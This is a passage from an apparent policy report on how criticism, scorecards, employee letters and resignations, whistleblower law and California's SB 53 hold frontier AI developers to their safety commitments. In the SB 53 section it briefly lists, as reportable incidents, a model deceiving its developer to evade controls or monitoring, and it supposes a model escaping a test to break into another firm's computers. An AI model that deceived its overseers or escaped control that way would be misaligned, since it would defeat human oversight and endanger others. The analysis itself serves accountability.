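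In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. They asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their work (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, but it also named three outside testers to TIME and said it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, only after the release.

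Google had a reasonable defence on timing, because neither pledge required a report on release day. One can also argue that a model's most serious risks arise inside the company, before public release, so the date of a model card matters less than the critics suggest. Google's earlier refusal to say whether governments had tested the model is harder to defend, since the Seoul pledge specifically covered that disclosure.

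Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives the release date as 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as last updated that day, so the card was available by release day. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it had included more essential information than in earlier cards. It also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate account of its tests under its safety framework. Google still did not name the outside testers, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 it gave only a short summary of the framework tests.

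This is probably the best evidence that public criticism can change what developers do, because critics asked for something specific and Google largely did it within eight months. But Google also had legal reasons to improve its reporting, since European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and California enacted SB 53 in September. No public evidence separates the effect of the criticism from that of the laws. The improvement was also limited to documentation, and Google has not said that the episode made it delay a model or test one more thoroughly.

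Other developers changed less in response to criticism. In 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. The White House pledge allowed for that answer, since it covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier.

### xAI's framework and the companies that answered surveys

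In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline. xAI published the finished framework in August, three months late and after releasing Grok 4. It was weaker in places than the draft. As with Google, either the criticism or the new European rules could explain the timing.

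xAI's framework improved little under further criticism. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with numerical thresholds, but its reviewers complained that the company had not specified what safeguards would follow if a model crossed one. In July 2026 they made much the same complaint and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. The framework's grade fell from D+ to D. The company also stopped answering the institute's survey, so poor grades may have made it less willing to cooperate.

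The December edition advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the survey. By the next edition, Meta had done so and the other two had not. Participation has grown since the first editions, but it did not grow in 2026. Five of nine companies replied that year, compared with five of eight for the December edition (Fortune, 2025). Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and noted that more than half the companies had replied, which was also true of the December edition.

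The results for companies' whistleblowing policies are similarly mixed. In December 2025 the institute praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for sharing more about their policies, and Anthropic promised to release a public version. In the same edition the institute urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to establish and publish such policies, and it repeated that advice to all three seven months later. Meta's policy scored reasonably well on its wording, but the reviewers found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company.

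Criticism had the least effect where improvement would have been a serious burden to the developer. In December the reviewers asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative capability thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anthropic revised its policy several times over the following months, but in July the reviewers made the same request. They had also told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws on AI safety, and in July they were still asking both companies to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would support a pause, but only if their competitors, including those in China, stopped too.

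A company can also reject the criteria. Mistral, which came last in July, told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, since Mistral's customers do control how they deploy its models. It is a weaker response to the reviewers' complaint that Mistral had published no safety framework, because a developer can test an open model before releasing it and publish the results. Meta has also released open models, and it has a framework.

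### Comparing two editions of the same scorecard

If bad grades reliably improved conduct, the companies at the bottom should catch up over time. The Future of Life Institute's scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F, went mostly the other way:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
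| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The average for these eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and only Meta improved. The grades may still have had an effect, because the companies might have done even worse without them. The two editions also measure slightly different things, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work to its domain on current harms. Two of the eight reviewers left and a new one joined. The institute keeps individual grades secret, so outsiders can't recalculate the results using only the six reviewers who graded both times. Changes as small as those of the top three companies could easily come from the change in reviewers.

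A rising grade is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which reviewers criticised the company for retreating from its pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, with commitments to third-party audits, so fuller documentation can evidently raise a company's grade more than dropping an important promise lowers it. Whether that weighting is right depends on how important a reader thinks the pause commitment was.

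New legal duties can raise grades too. The institute noted that five companies, including xAI and Meta, published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In December its reviewers had also praised Chinese companies for content labelling and incident reporting that Chinese law requires. Jin and Leslie also had difficulty separating the effects of law and publicity in Los Angeles. Hygiene scores rose almost as much where displaying the card was voluntary as where it was compulsory. This could mean that voluntary disclosure works, or that restaurants expected it to become compulsory soon.

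### Scorecards as evidence for legislators

Graders could also influence developers indirectly, by giving legislators and regulators the evidence they need to act. For example, a legislator who wants companies to hire independent auditors can cite a scorecard showing that one company has already promised to. Regulators can use the detailed scores to find gaps in a framework instead of reviewing it from scratch. American legislators have passed the bills that mirrored industry practice, so a grader who shows that the best practice is well above the average gives them a higher standard that they can still describe as industry practice.

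Research on disclosure does reach legislators, and the work on restaurant grade cards is a well-documented example. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after Jin and Leslie published their study. Ho and colleagues found that officials and commentators cited the finding on illness in 61 percent of the debates they identified. A single striking number can have that much influence and still spread for 16 years before anyone re-examines it. Legislators who quote an AI company's letter grade without checking what went into it run a similar risk.

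The documented uses in AI are more limited. The British parliamentarians based their letter on the missing Gemini report, not on a grade, and the letter did not lead to a British law. Peter Kyle, then the technology minister, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by early 2025 the government had delayed its plans. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments require companies to report publicly on what they had done, for instance after six months. They noted that White House pledges on sexual imagery from 2024 already followed some of their recommendations, but those pledges came before their study, so they cannot have resulted from it.

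The most suggestive case of public criticism influencing legislation is in California. In April 2025 Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune that if companies kept falling short of their commitments, legislators would have to enforce clear transparency requirements. SB 53, enacted that September, requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, which closes the timing gap that Google's defence relied on. The order of these events is only weak evidence that criticism influenced the law. The influence of legislation on the grading is easier to document. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the relevant provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois bill and the EU Code of Practice as a baseline for judging the companies.

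## Employees as a check through letters, resignations and whistleblowing

A developer's employees see the test results, the deadlines and the arguments about what to leave out of its publications, while graders can read only what it chooses to publish. Employees have put pressure on developers by signing letters, resigning in public and telling journalists or authorities what they know. So far they have won clearer concessions on who runs a company, and on what they may say after leaving it, than on how it tests or releases a model.

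### Where the leverage comes from and what weakens it

When colleagues cut a test short, an engineer may know months before any outsider could suspect it. Employees also have an authority that campaigners lack. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people does what its developers intend. If an outside critic had written the same thing, Anthropic could have replied that the critic had not seen its work.

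These employees are also hard to replace, because few researchers know how to train or test a frontier model and rivals compete for them. Jan Leike, who co-led a long-term safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within two weeks.

Equity discourages employees from resigning or speaking out. Much of their pay comes as shares that vest only after they have stayed for a set time. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Others who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably collected their shares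 first. Equity can thus delay a warning, and it gives the people who stay a financial interest in the next release.

Contracts can silence people after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, saying the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except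 where the terms bound both sides.

This is the clearest case of a disclosure changing a developer's conduct. The documents were specific, the change came within days, and no new law or deadline explains the timing. The change was also easy for OpenAI to make, since it did not have to delay a model or spend more on testing. In July of that year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would stop using them.

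Loyalty is harder to measure. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. An employee who believes this may worry that criticising Anthropic publicly will help a more careless company. Rapid hiring probably weakens collective action too. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has since grown to several thousand, so most of its staff never worked under its earliest safety promises and may not know which colleagues share their doubts.

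### Collective letters

In the largest show of employee power, OpenAI's staff turned against the non-profit board that was supposed to restrain the company. The board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to the organisation's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Over the following weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

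The employees' threat to leave worked because it was credible and almost unanimous. If they had left, OpenAI would have had almost no staff. Employees also had a financial motive, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk.

It is unclear whether this was a defeat for safety, because accounts differ on why the board dismissed Altman. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the board had acted because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the distrust was partly about safety. Either way, employees overrode the only people with the formal power to dismiss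 the chief executive, before the board had explained its reasons in any detail. This shows that staff pressure can protect a developer's leaders from accountability as well as increase it.

Seven months later a much smaller group asked for the freedom to criticise. The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had thirteen signatories, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it mostly covers illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

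- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed on the need for rigorous debate. It had dropped its non-disparagement terms two weeks before the letter, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. None of the leading developers adopted every commitment in the letter. The fourth was the most demanding, because it would have let an employee decide that the internal channels had failed.

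Employees have occasionally stopped a particular project. In 2018 several thousand Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in 2025. A similar effort in February 2026 was less successful. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept military uses that Anthropic had refused, and employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" urging their leaders to refuse too. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI early one evening. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people, so fewer than one in 1,000 of them had signed by then. OpenAI later signed its own contract with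 the Pentagon.

A later letter united staff from rival companies behind a milder request. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, arguing that AI may soon automate AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask any employer to stop any work, though news reports have often described the letter as a call for a slowdown.

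The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. A letter puts little pressure on a chief executive who signs it, but it may have more influence on a government, which cannot easily dismiss it as the view of a few discontented engineers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This aim seems reasonable, because a company is more likely to accept a joint limit if it knows that its rivals' researchers want one too.

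OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, described the pauses as partly a response to growing concern among staff. But OpenAI said it paused because of Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face incident. That incident had also alarmed employees, so it may have prompted both the letter and the pauses. On 28 August OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so the employees' concern evidently did not stop it from building more capable systems.

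### Public resignations

An employee who resigns gives up more than one who signs a letter, which makes the warning more believable. But the employee also loses access to the evidence, and internal debates lose a critic.

Leike's resignation was the one most closely tied to a specific promise. In July 2023 OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to his team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported that OpenAI had never come close to delivering the 20 percent. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across the company. Later that month it formed a board safety committee that included Altman, and in September 2024 it reorganised the committee without him. Outsiders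 learned of the apparent broken promise from people it affected, and OpenAI's changes to its oversight did not restore the promised computing power.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. He wrote that the world was in peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. NDTV called the letter "rather cryptic" and reported that some readers took it to mean that Anthropic had compromised on safety. Sharma did write that he had seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, but he identified no test that Anthropic had skipped and no commitment it had broken, so the company had little to answer. Later that month, Anthropic published a version of its safety framework that removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. No public evidence links his resignation to that change.

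Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Within about a day, his post had more than 115 million views. Unusually, colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

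Coxon told Axios, though, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would do so under pressure. His resignation is therefore evidence about what insiders believe, but quite weak evidence about whether Anthropic has kept to its framework.

The response was still larger than any a scorecard has produced. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would do the same. If the companies follow through, outsiders could see much more of the evidence.

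Coxon's resignation probably made the companies' promises more urgent, but how much credit Coxon deserves is uncertain because the companies had several other reasons to make them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, attribute the surge in public attention to AI risk first to Coxon's post and then to the chief executives' statements. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that the essay "isn't necessarily a direct response" to the resignation. Amodei also cited the Hugging Face incident, and senators were by then demanding answers from OpenAI. Some critics saw commercial motives, since a slowdown might protect the leading companies from open-source competitors.

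### Telling journalists and authorities

Disclosures can reveal whether a company followed its safety framework, but letters and resignations rarely do. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. One employee who worked on the tests said the testing had met the requirements and that the company was rethinking its approach.

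GPT-4o was one of the first major models that OpenAI tested under its Preparedness Framework, and the published results did not show that the testing had been rushed. The report does not seem to have led OpenAI to give testers more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. The framework set no minimum testing period, so OpenAI could shorten the tests without breaking an explicit promise.

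Employees have also gone to the government. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's employment agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and seek the company's consent before disclosing information to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. That September William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a Senate subcommittee information that no scorecard based on public documents could have found. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models.

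Employees who raise concerns take considerable risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said the company gave him a warning after he sent board members a memo about poor security. OpenAI said that it had not dismissed him for raising concerns, and that he had shared confidential information. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. An employee considering reporting a similar problem would want to know beforehand what the law protects.

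### Who the whistleblower laws protect

Regulators have a practical reason to protect insiders, who could tell them whether a company is complying with the law. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 gives special protection only to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a violation of SB 53, or of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but not proof.

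The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to journalists. A developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one, so a confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general about a violation.

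A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. It must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Employees may take little comfort in anonymity when only four or five people knew about the problem.

Employees can enforce these rights themselves by suing for damages, a court order and legal fees, whereas only the attorney general can seek the fines for SB 53's other violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Companies can nearly always find another reason for firing someone, so the burden of proof matters. If the employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

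The definition of a covered employee has drawn the most criticism. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An early draft had covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The narrower version protects the people most likely to understand a danger, and it spares companies complaints from staff who may have misunderstood a test. But it also lets companies influence who qualifies by how they assign responsibilities. Coxon, who worked on training research, might well have fallen outside the definition, and SB 53 would not have covered a social media post in any case.

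Illinois will have similar rules from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists anonymous reporting with monthly updates and quarterly summaries among the state's additions to California's approach, though California's SB 53 already requires these. A more distinctive addition lets covered employees use the Illinois attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The Illinois law also requires independent audits, which may give employees someone else to tell. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

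The European Union protects a much broader group. Its Whistleblower Directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act. The AI Office opened a channel for such reports in November 2025. People can use it in any official EU language and exchange messages with officials without giving their names. The directive also protects public disclosures in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

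American federal law has no equivalent. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements the year before, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors in any role who report violations of federal law or substantial and specific dangers from AI. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. The bill is still pending and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

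### An engineer discovers a skipped test

Suppose an engineer maintains a large AI developer's training computers. The developer's published framework requires a test for biological weapons ability before each release. She notices in the logs that nobody ran the test on a model the company released last week. She has no safety duties, and she wants to know whether the company can fire her for reporting the missed test.

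In California she is probably not a covered employee, so SB 53's own protections don't apply. She can still rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people it doesn't cover. Skipping the test is likely to count as a violation, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. But if the test appears only in a voluntary plan that the company keeps separate from its legal one, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy, she may have no violation to report. A safety researcher in the same position could instead report the danger itself, if it was serious and specific enough.

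Illinois's new whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, but the state's law does not require developers to publish frameworks until January 2028, so skipping a test during 2027 would not breach the state's framework duty. The engineer would probably fall outside the new whistleblower rules anyway, because the Illinois law closely follows California's definitions. The state's general Whistleblower Act would be more useful to her, since it also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

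New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, also covers dangers to public health or safety when no law has been broken. An engineer who reports such a danger after a skipped test could therefore be better protected in New York than in California, although New York's AI law has no whistleblower protections. She would have to convince a court that she reasonably believed there was a danger, and a missing test does not show that a model is dangerous. She would also generally have to try to alert her employer before going to the authorities.

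An employee in an AI developer's Dublin office could report a missing test to the EU's AI Office, whatever her job title. The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and she would need reasonable grounds to think the missing test breached that duty. If the company then dismissed her, it would have to prove that it had done so for another reason.

| Where she works | Telling a manager | Telling a regulator | Telling a journalist |
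|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected if she reasonably suspects a legal violation | Same | Not protected by these laws |
| Illinois, 2027 | Protected for a suspected violation or serious danger | Same | Not protected by these laws |
| New York | Protected for a suspected violation or serious danger | Same, usually after trying to alert the employer | Not protected by these laws |
| European Union | Protected for a suspected AI Act breach | Same | Protected only in limited circumstances |

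American federal law would help her in only a few ways. If the company had told investors that it ran the test, she could report a possible securities violation to the SEC. A 2016 trade secrets law also shields her from liability if she gives confidential information to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect her if she sends the logs to a newspaper, even though the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements through the press.

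## How California's SB 53 makes a voluntary plan binding

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The state leaves most of the content to each company, but penalises the company for breaking its promises or making false statements about them. This turns a voluntary plan into a legal standard, though one that each company sets for itself. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

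### One company's duties

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A company that plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts the training run, because the definition includes developers that intend to use that much computation. If the company had $2 billion in revenue last year, it is also a "large frontier developer", a category for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

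The company must first publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it reviews both before releasing a model, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The framework must cover all ten, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it uses them when it sees fit.

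The company must publish a report no later than the day it releases the model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The company must publish another report if it later releases a "substantially modified" version, but it explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

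If the company uses the model only internally, it does not have to publish a report. It must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may know nothing about a powerful model that a company has used for months.

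The company must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
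- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The list is narrow. If a thief copied the weights of the company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under the first item until somebody was hurt. If a model escaped a test and broke into another firm's computers without injuring anyone, the company would probably have to report this only if the model had deceived it in the process. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they would rarely know about one before the company did.

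Finally, the company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's consent or have to give advance notice. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore weaken it beforehand, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

A large frontier developer violates SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own framework. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework. For example, a company that skips a promised test has failed to comply with its framework, and if it then writes in a system card that it followed the framework, it has probably made a false statement as well.

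A company's liability depends largely on how much it promises. Two developers might release equally dangerous models without testing whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that had promised to run that test on every new model has broken the law. One that had promised to run it "where appropriate" can argue that it judged the test unnecessary, and it would probably win unless it had claimed to have run the test.

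SB 53 thus gives companies a reason to promise less or to keep their more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document. The attorney general could respond that a very vague framework doesn't describe the company's approach, and so isn't the document the law requires. That argument might work against a framework with no thresholds, but it would be harder to use against the hedged language that most companies already write.

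The law excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still be a violation. This exception matters because testing is uncertain. A developer might honestly report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, then learn a month later that a user got the model to display it. The exception covers only statements, so a company that innocently forgets a promised test has still failed to comply with its framework, though the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

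A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later check whether the redactions hid a broken promise. No official has to approve the redactions before publication, so a reader of a heavily redacted report has to trust the company's description.

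Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. A customer, competitor or watchdog group that finds a violation can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under these provisions. This protects companies from opportunistic lawsuits and avoids many conflicting rulings, but it leaves one office, with many other laws to enforce, to decide whether a broken promise has any legal consequence. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic reports, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

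### The compute threshold

Legislators used computation as a stand-in for danger because a company can estimate computation before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. In October 2025 the law firm Orrick noted in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* that more models could cross the threshold as computing advanced and investment grew. At least one leading developer has since found ways to build more capable models with less computation.

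In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 counts that training too, so most of that year's Claude models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

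SB 53 still covers Anthropic. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, and Anthropic treats itself as covered, since it publishes SB 53 compliance documents. But most of the duties apply to particular models, so a covered company can release a highly capable model without having to report on it.

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Does it extend to the developer's models below the threshold? |
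|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | No | Yes | Not required |
| Publish a report with each release | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments | No |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | No | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Encouraged but not required |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about its framework | Probably not |
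| Protect covered employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel | Yes |

The whistleblower rules in the last row cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so the law could protect a safety researcher who reports a danger in a smaller model, even though the company itself had no duty to disclose that danger.

A company can also choose to apply its framework to smaller models. It is unclear whether the attorney general could then fine the company for breaking a promise about a smaller model. The penalty covers failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which favours the attorney general. But the act requires that framework only for frontier models and defines catastrophic risk in terms of those models, so the company would have a serious defence.

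Later training can bring a model over the threshold. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 9 × 10^25 falls short. If the developer later trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26. The updated version is then a frontier model, and the developer must issue a report when releasing it. A business that lightly adapts another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computation itself.

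Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is harder to classify. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. SB 53 counts the computation used for a model's original training run and later modifications, but does not mention computation used to train a separate teacher model. On the most natural reading, the larger model's computation would not count toward the small model's total.

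The problem is worse for a company that never crosses the threshold, because it has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models or large its revenue. The legislature foresaw a version of this, warning in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may become dangerous and require further legislation. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that models at the frontier can also fall below the threshold.

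The revenue test also has a gap, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could train an enormous model and owe only the basic duties. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but a model's danger has no necessary connection to its developer's sales. Still, the test often does what Tran (2025) says it does in *Governing Frontier AI*, which is to put the heaviest burdens on the most powerful and potentially riskiest companies.

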